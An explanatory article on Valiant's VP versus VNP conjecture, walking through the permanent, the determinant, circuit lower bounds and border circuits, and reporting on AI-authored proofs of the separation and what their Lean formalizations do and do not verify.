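# How OpenAI's preprint proves that VP and VNP are different

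## The permanent, the determinant and Valiant's conjecture

Algebraic complexity theory studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Its central question goes back to 1979, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, and conjectured that they differ. VP contains the polynomials that a short computation can produce. VNP contains those obtained by adding up possibly exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and it stayed open for 47 years.

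On November 23, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs within hours of each other. Anthropic's paper, which names the company's AI model Claude as its author, came first, followed by OpenAI's preprint "VP and VNP are different". Both study one polynomial, the permanent of a matrix. According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both papers show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Valiant had shown in 1979 why such a bound implies that the classes VP and VNP are different.

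### The same products with different signs

Take an n × n matrix, a square table of numbers or variables, and pick one entry from every row so that no column comes up twice. Multiply the n chosen entries. There are n! ways to pick, and the permanent is the sum of all n! products:

per(A) = Σ a(1, π(1)) · a(2, π(2)) ⋯ a(n, π(n))

Here a(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, and π runs over all permutations of the numbers 1 to n. The determinant is the sum of the same products, except that half of them have a minus sign. A product has a minus sign when sorting its permutation into the order 1, 2, …, n takes an odd number of swaps.

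The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has two products, 1 · 4 = 4 and 2 · 3 = 6. Its determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. A 3 × 3 matrix has six products, and the determinant subtracts three of them.

The permanent and the determinant of an n × n matrix are both polynomials of degree n in the matrix's n² entries. The determinant is a basic tool of linear algebra and can be used, for instance, to check whether a system of n linear equations in n unknowns has exactly one solution. The permanent is used in combinatorics to count assignments. Suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. Each way of giving every worker a different job that they can do adds 1 to the permanent, so the permanent is the number of such assignments.

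### Algebraic circuits and the class VP

An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, and each step adds or multiplies two earlier results. Intermediate results can be reused any number of times. The size of the circuit is the number of operations. Computing ad + bc takes three operations, while ad − bc takes four because subtraction requires multiplying by the constant −1. Reuse can save many operations. A circuit can compute x¹⁶ from x with four squarings, while a formula, which can use each intermediate result only once, needs fifteen multiplications.

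The constants come from a fixed field, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. The circuit has to produce the polynomial itself, not just match its values on some set of inputs. For example, x and x² agree on the inputs 0 and 1, but they are different polynomials, so a circuit that produces x does not count as a circuit for x².

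Complexity theorists study how circuit size grows with n, so they work with families that contain one polynomial for each n, such as the n × n permanents. A family is in VP if the number of variables, the degree and the size of the smallest circuit all grow at most polynomially in n. Bürgisser (2024), in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*, a survey of the field that grew out of Valiant's paper, calls the restriction on the degree essential. Without it, VP would include the family x^(2ⁿ), which has degree 2ⁿ but can be computed with n squarings. The circuits for different n need not be related, and there need not be any method for finding them. A lower bound against such circuits is therefore stronger than a lower bound against algorithms built from the same operations.

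The determinant is in VP, even though its formula has n! terms, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). Once every entry below the diagonal is zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, here 1 · (−2) = −2. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ operations. The same row operations can change the permanent, which in the example goes from 10 to −2.

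Gaussian elimination uses division, which is not allowed in circuits. In 1973, Volker Strassen gave a general method for removing divisions, which replaces each quotient with a power series and drops the terms whose degree is too high. Bürgisser notes that this yields a circuit for the determinant with size of order n⁵. The oldest direct method, which the astronomer Le Verrier found in 1840, computes the determinant from the traces of powers of the matrix, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the determinant is half of (the trace squared minus the trace of the square). The example matrix has trace 5 and its square has trace 29, so its determinant is (25 − 29)/2 = −2. Le Verrier's method requires dividing by n!, which is impossible in some fields. Berkowitz's 1984 algorithm works over every field and produces circuits with size of order n⁴.

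### VNP and the cost of the permanent

A family f is in VNP if there is a family g in VP such that

f(x) = Σ g(x, e)

where e runs over all strings of m zeros and ones, and m grows at most polynomially in n. Each single value g(x, e) is cheap. There are 2ᵐ of them, though, and the definition offers no quicker way to get their sum than to compute them all. Every family in VP is also in VNP, since g may have no extra variables to sum over. Valiant's conjecture is that the converse fails.

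Why the permanent belongs to VNP is easiest to see from a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963. Multiply the row sums of the example matrix: (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. Expanding the brackets gives four products, 1 · 3 + 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 + 2 · 4. The two in the middle make up the permanent. The outer two are unwanted because they use the same column twice. To get rid of them, subtract what the same calculation gives with only the first column (1 · 3 = 3) and with only the second (2 · 4 = 8). The result is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. For larger matrices the subtraction removes some products too often, so the formula adds them back, and so on through all sets of columns:

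per(A) = Σ (−1)^(n − |S|) · ∏ᵢ (sum of the entries of row i in the columns of S)

where S runs over all subsets of the columns and |S| is the number of columns in S. Now encode S as a string of bits, with eⱼ = 1 if column j is in S and eⱼ = 0 if not. The term for S becomes

g(a, e) = ∏ⱼ (2eⱼ − 1) · ∏ᵢ (Σⱼ eⱼ · a(i, j))

Each factor 2eⱼ − 1 is 1 or −1, and their product is the sign. The polynomial g has degree 3n and a circuit of roughly 2n² operations, so it is in VP. The permanent is the sum of g over all 2ⁿ bit strings.

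Ryser's formula also gives an upper bound: adding up all the terms takes on the order of n² · 2ⁿ operations. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) compares the growth rates, leaving out constant factors:

| Matrix | Products in the definition (n!) | Determinant, about n⁴ | Permanent by Ryser's formula, about n² · 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
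| 20 × 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 | about 420 million |
| 30 × 30 | a number with 33 digits | 810,000 | about 970 billion |

More than sixty years of research have improved very little on Ryser's formula. Aaronson puts the best known upper bound at about 2ⁿ, so adding a row and a column still roughly doubles the work.

### Why one polynomial is enough

Valiant compared polynomials by substitution. A polynomial f is a projection of g if replacing each variable of g with a variable or a constant gives f. For instance, x² + y is a projection of the 2 × 2 permanent ad + bc, obtained by replacing a and d with x, b with y, and c with 1. Valiant proved that over any field whose characteristic is not 2, every family in VNP is a projection of the permanent, meaning that the n-th polynomial of the family is a projection of a permanent whose size is at most polynomial in n. Complexity theorists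 therefore call the permanent family VNP-complete.

A projection only relabels the inputs of a circuit, so it doesn't make the circuit larger. Suppose the t × t permanent had circuits of size t^c, for some constant c. A VNP family whose n-th member is a projection of the permanent of size n^k would then have circuits of size n^(ck), which is still polynomial in n. Polynomial-size circuits for the permanent would thus put all of VNP into VP. Conversely, if the permanent has no such circuits, it is itself a family in VNP but outside VP. Valiant's conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

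Surprisingly, substitution alone is enough for this. The proof, which Bürgisser outlines, uses graphs. A matrix can be read as a network of points and arrows, where a(i, j) is the weight of the arrow from point i to point j. A permutation picks one arrow leaving each point and one entering it. These arrows form cycles that together cover all the points, so the choice is called a cycle cover. The permanent is the sum, over all cycle covers, of the product of the weights of their arrows.

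A polynomial in VNP is a sum of g(x, e) over all bit strings e. Valiant had shown that one may assume g has a small formula, and a formula of size less than s translates into a graph with at most s points whose permanent is g. Some of the graph's arrows carry the variables x, and others carry the variables y₁, …, yₘ, which the sum replaces with every combination of 0s and 1s. The remaining step is to modify the graph so that its permanent equals the whole sum.

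For one variable y, a cycle cover containing an arrow with weight y contributes when y = 1 and vanishes when y = 0, so it counts once, while a cover without such an arrow counts twice. To reproduce these counts, Valiant's construction gives each y-arrow the weight 1 and adds for each y a separate piece of graph, the rosette, with one special arrow for every y-arrow in the main graph. The rosette has exactly one cycle cover for each non-empty choice of special arrows and two for the empty choice. A gadget of three points connects each special arrow to its partner in the main graph, with weights chosen so that the contributions of all covers containing just one of the two arrows cancel out. The rosettes need at most 2s points and the gadgets at most 3s, so the finished graph has at most 6s, and the polynomial is a projection of a permanent of that size.

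The gadget contains the weights ½ and −½, so it requires a field whose characteristic is not 2. The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or zero if no such number exists. It is zero for the rational, real and complex numbers, and p for the integers modulo a prime p. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so there is no ½.

A cleverer gadget would not help in characteristic 2 either. There 1 + 1 = 0, so −1 = 1, the minus signs in the determinant make no difference, and the permanent equals the determinant. For the same reason, the determinant and permanent of a whole-number matrix always have the same parity, as −2 and 10 do. So in characteristic 2 the permanent is in VP, and a proof that VP and VNP differ there has to use another polynomial. Valiant had one, the Hamilton cycle polynomial, which is the sum of those products in the permanent whose permutation runs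 through all n points in a single cycle. For n = 3 only two of the six products remain, a(1, 2) · a(2, 3) · a(3, 1) and a(1, 3) · a(3, 2) · a(2, 1). This family is VNP-complete over every field. Bürgisser had shown that whether VP and VNP differ depends only on the field's characteristic, so a proof need not treat every field separately.

### The permanent as a determinant

One form of the question is older than circuits. Changing one sign turns the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix into a determinant, since ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). In 1913 George Pólya asked whether some pattern of sign changes does the same for larger matrices, and Gábor Szegő showed that year that none does. In 1961 Marcus and Minc ruled out a wider class of substitutions, in which each entry of the new n × n matrix may be any linear combination of the old entries.

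The n × n permanent can be written as the determinant of a larger matrix. Bürgisser cites a construction by Bruno Grenet that uses a matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1, where each entry is a linear expression in the variables and may include a constant term. For n = 3 this gives size 7, which is optimal. Valiant's permanent versus determinant question was whether matrices of polynomial size suffice in general. A superpolynomial lower bound on circuits for the permanent shows that they do not, because a determinant of polynomial size would give a circuit of polynomial size. The reverse implication is open, since nobody knows whether every family in VP is a projection of polynomially large determinants.

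The best lower bound in Bürgisser's survey is n²/2, which Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004 over the complex numbers. By October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, included one with a cubic lower bound. The range between n³ and 2ⁿ was still open.

### Lower bounds before November 2026

A polynomial of degree n in n variables can have exponentially many coefficients, but a small circuit contains only a few constants, so over an infinite field most polynomials have no small circuit. This argument doesn't show that any particular polynomial lacks one. For explicit polynomials and unrestricted circuits, the best lower bounds came from a method that Strassen introduced in 1973 and extended with Walter Baur in 1983.

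Consider the polynomial x₁ᴺ + … + x_Nᴺ over the complex numbers. Baur and Strassen showed that a circuit for a polynomial can be turned into a circuit for all its partial derivatives that is larger by at most a constant factor. Here the derivatives are, up to a constant, the powers of the variables with exponent N − 1. Setting each of these powers equal to 1 gives a system of equations with (N − 1)ᴺ solutions. The circuit for the derivatives describes the same system with one quadratic equation for each of its s multiplications and linear equations for its additions. By Bézout's theorem, a classical result of algebraic geometry, such a system has at most 2ˢ isolated solutions. So 2ˢ is at least (N − 1)ᴺ, and s is at least of order N log N. The same bound holds for the size of the original circuit, since the two sizes differ by at most a constant factor.

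That is a modest gain over the trivial bound, which is of order N because a circuit must use every variable. The method cannot prove a bound above order N log d, because N equations of degree d have at most dᴺ isolated solutions, and d is at most polynomial for families in VP or VNP. An n × n matrix has n² variables, and in 2024 Bürgisser reported that nobody knew how to prove even a bound of order n² log n for its permanent. The smallest circuit for the permanent might have had any size between roughly n² and 2ⁿ.

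Superpolynomial lower bounds did exist for restricted circuits, and the one closest to the general case was for circuits of constant depth. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to the output. In a constant-depth circuit this length may not grow with n, but a single operation may add or multiply any number of earlier results. Until 2021, the best lower bound for depth three was almost cubic. That year Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas, in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds Against Low-Depth Algebraic Circuits*, proved a superpolynomial lower bound for every constant depth.

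Their hard polynomial is iterated matrix multiplication, the top left entry of the product of d matrices of size n × n whose entries are all different variables. They first considered circuits in which no intermediate product contains two variables from the same matrix. They arranged the coefficients of the polynomial in a large table and showed that its rank, the number of independent rows, is higher than small, low-depth circuits of this kind can produce. They then showed how to convert any constant-depth circuit into one of this kind. The conversion multiplies the size by a factor exponential in d, so d must be tiny compared with n, and they took it to be at most (log n)/100. For circuits with a single layer of multiplications, the resulting lower bound on size is n to a power of order √d.

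The conversion needed a field whose characteristic is zero or greater than d. *Low-depth algebraic circuit lower bounds over any field* (Forbes, 2025) describes how to avoid this condition. The same techniques give superpolynomial lower bounds for constant-depth circuits computing the permanent over finite fields. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) still counted these bounds among the strongest unconditional lower bounds for algebraic circuits.

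None of this separated VP from VNP. Iterated matrix multiplication is in VP, since multiplying the matrices one after another takes about d · n³ operations, so the theorem of Limaye and colleagues shows how much larger a circuit must be when it has to be shallow. Valiant and others had proved in 1983 that any circuit for a VP family can be flattened to a depth of order (log n)² with only a polynomial increase in size. Flattening it to constant depth increases the size by more than a polynomial but less than an exponential factor. A strong enough lower bound at constant depth would therefore have been sufficient to separate the two classes, as *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022) notes, citing a 2008 result. The known bounds were too weak, and they weaken rapidly as depth increases. The one for iterated matrix multiplication stops being superpolynomial once the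 number of multiplication layers reaches about log log d.

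## What the OpenAI preprint proves and what Lean has checked

The lower bound in OpenAI's preprint has no restriction on depth. It applies to every algebraic circuit that computes the permanent:

*Over every field whose characteristic is not 2, an algebraic circuit for the n × n permanent has size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))).*

Aaronson states the bound using Ω, which stands for an unspecified constant factor, meaning that for some c > 0 the circuit's size is at least exp(c · (log n)^(5/4)). The circuit may contain any constants from the field. The fields covered include the rational, real and complex numbers and all finite fields of odd characteristic. Characteristic 2 is excluded because the permanent is easy to compute there.

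Ω usually means that the bound holds for all sufficiently large n. Complexity theorists sometimes use it to mean only that the bound holds for infinitely many n, and Aaronson doesn't specify which version the preprint proves. The difference doesn't matter for Valiant's conjecture, because a family is in VP only if a single polynomial bounds its circuit size for every n. A bound that holds for infinitely many n is therefore enough to show that the permanent is not in VP.

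The two readings also differ less than they seem to, because the permanent never gets easier to compute as the matrix grows. An n × n matrix can be extended by one row and one column, with a 1 in the new bottom right corner and zeros in the other new entries. This doesn't change the permanent, so a circuit for size n + 1 also yields one for size n. If the bound holds only at certain sizes, each at most the square of the one before, then for any n in between, the nearest such size below n has a logarithm of at least (log n)/2. The bound at that size carries over to n, with c replaced by about 0.42c. The weaker reading would leave real gaps only if the sizes were much further apart.

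### How fast the bound grows

The bound is easier to compare with a polynomial when it has n as its base. Since (log n)^(5/4) is log n times (log n)^(1/4),

exp((log n)^(5/4)) = n^((log n)^(1/4))

A polynomial such as n³ has a fixed exponent. Here the exponent grows with n, but only as the fourth root of a logarithm. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the values are:

| n | Exponent | Lower bound | 2ⁿ, roughly the best upper bound |
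|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 2 | n² = 2^32 | 2^65,536 |
| 2^256 | 4 | n⁴ = 2^1,024 | 2^(2^256) |
| 2^4,096 | 8 | n⁸ = 2^32,768 | 2^(2^4,096) |

The exponent doubles only when n is raised to the 16th power, but the bound still grows faster than any polynomial. It exceeds n^a once log₂ n exceeds a⁴, so it exceeds n¹⁰ once n exceeds 2^10,000.

The theorem has almost no content for matrices of practical size. For example, it does not rule out a fast circuit for the 100 × 100 permanent. With the constant c set to 1, the new bound does not reach n², the order of the trivial lower bound, until n = 65,536. At n = 2^20, where the matrix has about a trillion entries, the exponent is 2.11 and the new bound is about five times the trivial one. If c were ½, the new bound would not reach n² until n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

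The lower bound is also far below the upper bound from Ryser's formula, which is roughly 2ⁿ operations. At n = 65,536, the lower bound is about 4.3 billion operations, while 2ⁿ has 19,729 digits. The theorem does not rule out circuits of size n^(log n), which would be a vast improvement on Ryser's formula.

### Other polynomials and the determinant

Over the fields that the theorem covers, the permanent's lower bound implies a bound of the same form for every VNP-complete family, including the Hamilton cycle polynomial. Suppose the n × n permanent is a projection of the m-th member of another family, with m = n^k. Projections don't enlarge circuits, so a circuit for that member also has size at least exp(c · (log n)^(5/4)). Since log n = (log m)/k, this is exp(c′ · (log m)^(5/4)) with c′ = c/k^(5/4), so only the constant changes. An exponential bound would weaken more, because 2ⁿ would become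 2^(m^(1/k)).

The theorem also answers Valiant's permanent versus determinant question in the negative. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the Claude paper in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). We can find how large the matrix must be by filling in the sizes.

Suppose the n × n permanent is the determinant of an m × m matrix whose entries are linear expressions in the variables, possibly with constant terms. The permanent has degree n and the determinant has degree at most m, so m is at least n. Computing one entry takes at most n² multiplications by constants and n² additions. All m² entries together take at most 2m²n² operations, which is no more than 2m⁴. Berkowitz's algorithm then computes the determinant in order m⁴ operations. The result is a circuit for the permanent whose size is at most a constant times m⁴, and the theorem requires

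constant · m⁴ ≥ exp(c · (log n)^(5/4))

Taking fourth roots replaces c with c/4, so m is at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). Aaronson states this corollary with the exponent 4/3 from the Claude paper, and the derivation is the same.

The previous lower bounds on m were quadratic and, since October, cubic. The new bound eventually becomes far stronger, but only for very large n. If c = 1 and other constant factors are ignored, its exponent is a quarter of (log₂ n)^(1/4), which exceeds 3 only when n is above 2^20,736. For smaller n, the cubic bound is stronger.

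A lower bound of this size for determinants alone would not have settled Valiant's conjecture. One can flatten a circuit for a VP family to a depth of order (log n)², then write out each intermediate result as often as the circuit uses it. This gives a formula of size n^(O(log n)), and Valiant showed how to turn a formula into a determinant of about the same size. So even if the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, the determinants obtained this way could have size n^(O(log n)), well above exp((log n)^(5/4)).

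### Border circuits

According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), the preprint also contains a stronger result, that the bound exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) holds even for border circuits, which only have to approximate the permanent arbitrarily closely.

A small example shows why approximating a polynomial can be cheaper than computing it. Suppose the only allowed building blocks are cubes of linear expressions, and the aim is to write x²y as a sum of as few of them as possible, with constant coefficients. Three are enough:

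x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³)/6

Two cubes of linear expressions are not enough to write x²y as a linear combination. Over the complex numbers, constant coefficients can be absorbed into the cubes, so it is enough to rule out x²y = a³ + b³ for linear expressions a and b. The sum a³ + b³ factors into a + b, a + ωb and a + ω²b, where ω is a complex cube root of 1 other than 1 itself. If a and b are not multiples of each other, no two of these factors are multiples of each other, but x²y contains the factor x twice. If a and b are multiples of each other, the sum is a constant times a single cube, and x²y does not have that form.

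Yet two cubes can come as close to x²y as one likes. Expanding the first cube gives

((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

and the last two terms vanish as ε goes to 0. At x = 2 and y = 3, where x²y is 12, the approximation is 12.1809 for ε = 0.01 and 12.018009 for ε = 0.001. Setting ε to 0 outright is impossible because the expression divides by ε. The coefficients 1/(3ε) grow without limit as the approximation improves, and no choice of ε gives x²y itself.

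Border circuits apply the same idea to additions and multiplications. Their constants may depend on ε, and may even grow without bound as ε approaches 0, as long as the circuit computes the desired polynomial plus terms that contain a factor of ε. This definition doesn't use distance, so it also works over finite fields. The size is again the number of operations.

An ordinary circuit is a border circuit whose constants happen not to depend on ε. A lower bound against border circuits therefore includes the bound against exact ones. To go in the other direction, one has to recover the exact polynomial from its approximations. For x²y this is easy. Call the approximation p(ε). It is a quadratic polynomial in ε, and every quadratic polynomial satisfies

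p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3)

At x = 2 and y = 3, the three values on the right are 39, 84 and 147. None is close to the exact answer, but they combine to give it: 117 − 252 + 147 = 12. In general, the method needs one more copy of the circuit than the highest power of ε in the result. A circuit can reach ε^(2ˢ) in s steps by repeated squaring, so the number of copies may be exponential in the circuit's size. A superpolynomial bound against exact circuits therefore does not by itself rule out small border circuits for the permanent, but the border bound does.

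Some proof methods give border bounds automatically. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when certain determinants formed from its entries are all zero, and a limit of zeros is zero, so a limit of matrices of rank at most r also has rank at most r. Lower bounds proved using rank, such as Limaye and colleagues' bound for shallow circuits, therefore also hold for limits. According to Aaronson, both November proofs end with diagonalization, which has no such general guarantee. A polynomial constructed to differ from every easy polynomial might still be a limit of easy ones, and a proof has to rule this out separately.

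The border bound matters most for Geometric Complexity Theory, a program that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed in 2001 to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry and representation theory. Their central conjecture is that determinants of polynomial size cannot express the permanent even as a limit. If m × m determinants could approximate the permanent in this sense, replacing each determinant with its circuit, as above, would give border circuits of size of order m⁴, and the border bound would again make m superpolynomial. A correct border bound over the complex numbers therefore proves the conjecture, although Aaronson notes that neither November paper uses the program's methods.

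### What Lean guarantees

凤凰网 describes the preprint as a 30-page paper with OpenAI as its only named author. OpenAI attributes the work to an unnamed internal model. About 440,000 lines of Lean code accompany the paper, but they reportedly cover only the bound against exact circuits. 凤凰网 reports that the border bound appears only in the paper.

Lean is a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and a few basic axioms. This check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof or whether a person could follow it. The length of the code is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty, because a formal proof has to include everything that a paper skips as routine, along with any background results that Lean's libraries lack. Readers can trust the result without reading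 most of the 440,000 lines.

People still need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, because a Lean file can build without an error and not prove what it appears to prove. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files that all build without an error. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number.

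Automated checks catch three of the six tricks. One file adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, and another has a placeholder where the proof should be. Both show up in Lean's report of the axioms that a theorem uses. A third file turns off the kernel's check, and running the stored proof through the kernel exposes it.

The other three files pass every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel, because their proofs are correct. But the theorems they prove are not the advertised ones, and only a reader who looks at the definitions will notice. One file works in a number system whose only element is 0, so 2 + 2 and 5 are equal. Another redefines the plus sign so that it gives a result one too large. The file about primes leaves out the condition that a prime is at least 2.

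A formal statement of a lower bound for the permanent could be wrong in similar ways. If the definition of a circuit did not allow it to reuse intermediate results, the theorem would be about formulas, and a bound for formulas does not imply the same bound for circuits. If the only permitted constants were 0, 1 and −1, circuits with other constants might still be small. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because one constant c > 0 must work for all large n. If c could depend on n, the statement would be trivial, since for each n a small enough c makes exp(c · (log n)^(5/4)) smaller than the size of any circuit. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement, which is also true of the determinant.

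Such a mismatch need not be a mistake, since a company may formalize only part of what it announces. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI had announced. It also quotes a statement in Anthropic's paper that AI models had compared the Lean proof with the printed one.

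If 凤凰网's description is right, the Lean proof of the permanent bound is also weaker than the paper's full result. The gap matters less here, because the bound against exact circuits is enough to prove Valiant's conjecture. The corollary on determinants follows from that bound in a few lines. The border bound, and with it the conjecture of Mulmuley and Sohoni, depends on the written argument.

### Human review

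OpenAI published the preprint in a GitHub repository that it had opened on October 6 for mathematical results by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the repository's protocols for revising and citing papers. The company drew up these protocols with advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction in October that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

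The warning had some basis. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which describes that rate of repair as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems for the 42% of results with a complete Lean proof. These figures concern earlier papers, but they are a reason to trust the preprint's border bound less than its bound against exact circuits.

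Public reports from the days after November 23 mention no complete human check of the preprint. 凤凰网 wrote on November 25 that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's code had gone through peer review. In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a reader's contribution to the Czech site Root.cz, miho also found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The piece mentions outside machine checks with three independently written programs, but only for Anthropic's code.

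Early expert comments addressed the significance of the results more than the details of the argument. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), written for China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told New Scientist the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, and that it remained to be seen how widely the new tools apply. A day after the release, Aaronson compared the two proofs based on "what little I understand so far."

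He thought the Lean proofs certified the results well beyond what a journal would normally demand, so he did not regard correctness as the open issue. He expected critics to seize on harmless differences between the code and the papers. By December 3, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, was describing both proofs as Lean-verified without qualification. That position is reasonable for the bound against exact circuits, because Lean checks every step of a proof, which a referee rarely does when the proof is long. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is much less work than refereeing 30 pages.

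Understanding the proof is a separate task, and Lean is of little help with it. When OpenAI announced its result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other results in October, it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* says the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to study those results. According to Novaknown, three academics took on this job for the Exponential Time Hypothesis result without payment or a confidentiality agreement. A similar group for VP and VNP would have to work out which ideas in the preprint apply elsewhere and check the border bound line by line.

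## How the proof compresses circuits

Early commentary says little about how the preprint works. After a first reading, Aaronson described its main construction as a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening, which a diagonalization at the end turns into a lower bound. He calls diagonalization the oldest trick in the book, so the new part of the proof is probably the compression. He doesn't say what becomes shorter, which could be a circuit, the description of a circuit, a list of variables or a sum. Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity covers only the method of the Claude paper, and neither 凤凰网 nor 张 describes any step of OpenAI's argument. None of the four gives the preprint's lemmas or their quantitative bounds.

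Standard results narrow down how the proof might compress circuits. They show what can be shortened, what must be given up in return, and how strong a compression must be to help prove a lower bound for the permanent. Such proofs usually split a circuit by degree and reduce its depth, but none of these accounts confirms that the preprint uses these methods.

### Why no method shrinks every circuit

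Repeated squaring computes x¹⁶ in four multiplications instead of fifteen because all sixteen factors are the same. The product x₁x₂⋯x₁₆ has the same degree, but computing it takes at least fifteen operations because each operation combines only two results and the sixteen variables are all different.

The trick for x¹⁶ uses a pattern in one polynomial, but a compression step in a lower bound proof has to work for a whole class of computations, including those without any visible pattern. It also can't reduce the size of every circuit, since the smallest circuit for a polynomial can't be made smaller.

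A counting argument shows that very few polynomials have short circuits. The smallest field that the preprint's theorem covers has three elements. Over this field, a polynomial in 20 variables with no exponent above 1 is determined by the coefficients of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 products of distinct variables. Each coefficient has three possible values, so there are 3^1,048,576 such polynomials, or about 2^1,661,953. In a circuit with 50,000 operations, each step adds or multiplies two of at most 50,023 inputs and earlier results, so there are at most 2^1,611,030 such circuits. Fewer than one in 2^50,000 of the polynomials therefore has a circuit of this size.

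A compression must therefore make the circuit worse in some other respect, as depth reduction does, or rely on an extra assumption. Here the extra assumption is that the permanent has small circuits.

### Splitting a circuit by degree

The n × n permanent has degree n, but a circuit for it may compute intermediate results of far higher degree. A circuit can reach degree 2ˢ by squaring s times, then cancel the excess terms later. Most arguments about circuits start by removing these high-degree intermediate results.

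The method is to replace each intermediate result f with separate parts f₀, f₁, …, f_d, where fᵢ contains the terms of degree i and d is the degree of the final polynomial. Parts of higher degree can be dropped, because multiplication never lowers the degree of a term, so they cannot contribute to the final result. Additions and multiplications then follow the rules

(f + g)ᵢ = fᵢ + gᵢ

(f · g)ᵢ = f₀gᵢ + f₁gᵢ₋₁ + … + fᵢg₀

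For example, computing (1 + x)⁴ up to degree 2 starts with the parts 1 and x. Squaring gives 1, 2x and x². Squaring again gives 1 in degree 0, 2x + 2x = 4x in degree 1, and x² + 4x² + x² = 6x² in degree 2. The computation omits 4x³ and x⁴ because their degrees are above 2.

Each addition becomes d + 1 additions. Each multiplication becomes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 multiplications and d(d + 1)/2 additions, for a total of (d + 1)² operations. A circuit of size s therefore becomes one of size at most s(d + 1)². For the 100 × 100 permanent, where d = 100, the factor is 10,201. This is a large increase in practice, but a polynomial-size circuit stays polynomial in size because d is at most polynomial in n.

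### Rebuilding a circuit with small depth

Once every intermediate result has a single degree, one can flatten the circuit to a depth of order (log n)². Valiant proved this 1983 theorem with Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff, and Fortnow cites it in Computational Complexity.

Their construction cuts a computation in the middle of its degree instead of the middle of its length. Take an intermediate result u of degree 8 and trace the computation backwards. At an addition, follow either term. At a multiplication, follow the factor of higher degree. The degree never increases along the way, and every such trail passes exactly one multiplication t = t₁ · t₂ where t has degree above 4 and its heavier factor t₁ has degree at most 4. Collecting all the trails gives

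u = Σ [u : t] · t₁ · t₂

where t runs over all multiplications at which some trail crosses the cut, and [u : t] stands for everything by which the rest of the computation multiplies t on the way to u. All three factors have degree at most 4. For t₁ this holds by the choice of t, and t₂ is no heavier than t₁. The factor [u : t] makes up the difference between the degree of u, which is 8, and that of t, which is more than 4.

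Suppose a circuit multiplies x₁, x₂, …, x₈ together one at a time. The only crossing is the step that multiplies x₁x₂x₃x₄ by x₅, so the formula reads

x₁x₂⋯x₈ = (x₆x₇x₈) · (x₁x₂x₃x₄) · x₅

A single product is easy to regroup without the theorem. The theorem is useful for circuits in which thousands of trails share intermediate results. The sum has one term per crossing multiplication rather than one per trail, and there can be exponentially more trails than multiplications.

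The next round cuts the factors again, using a similar formula for the factors [u : t]. Since each round halves the degree, about log₂ d rounds are enough. Each round sums at most s products, and adding them in pairs takes depth log₂ s. When s and d are polynomial in n, the total depth is of order (log n)².

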